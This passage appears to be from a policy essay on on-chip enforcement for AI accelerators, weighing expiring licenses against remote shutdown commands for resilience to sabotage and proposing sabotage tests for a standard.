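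Chips already carry some of this risk, because anyone who stole a manufacturer's signing key could distribute firmware that stopped the chips from working. But today owners can test an update on a few machines or refuse it, and an expiring license takes away much of that choice.

The danger varies greatly between mechanisms. A location ping only requires the chip to sign a number, so a false request can't stop it from computing, although a flaw in the added code might let an attacker compromise the chip. An expiring license can stop the chip, but only after a delay. A remote shutdown command can stop it immediately, and a tamper response that an attacker can trigger from the network could destroy it.

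A regulator that wants enforcement should therefore prefer expiring licenses to shutdown commands. Suppose licenses last 30 days, expire on different dates across the fleet, and renew when they have 10 days left. If an attacker took the licensing service offline, no chip would stop for the first 10 days. After two weeks, about 20% would have stopped, and those chips could all restart once the service returned. The disadvantage is that if the regulator refused to renew an owner's licenses, the owner might keep computing for up to 10 more days.

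A standard should require tests for sabotage as well as evasion. Testers would receive one stolen signing key and control of the licensing server, and try to stop as many chips as possible. To pass, the accelerators should keep running for at least 10 days, and no command from the network should cause permanent damage. Passing would probably require a backup licensing service with separate keys and staff. If the manufacturer published the relevant logic, foreign customers could repeat the test on their own chips without having to trust a US laboratory.
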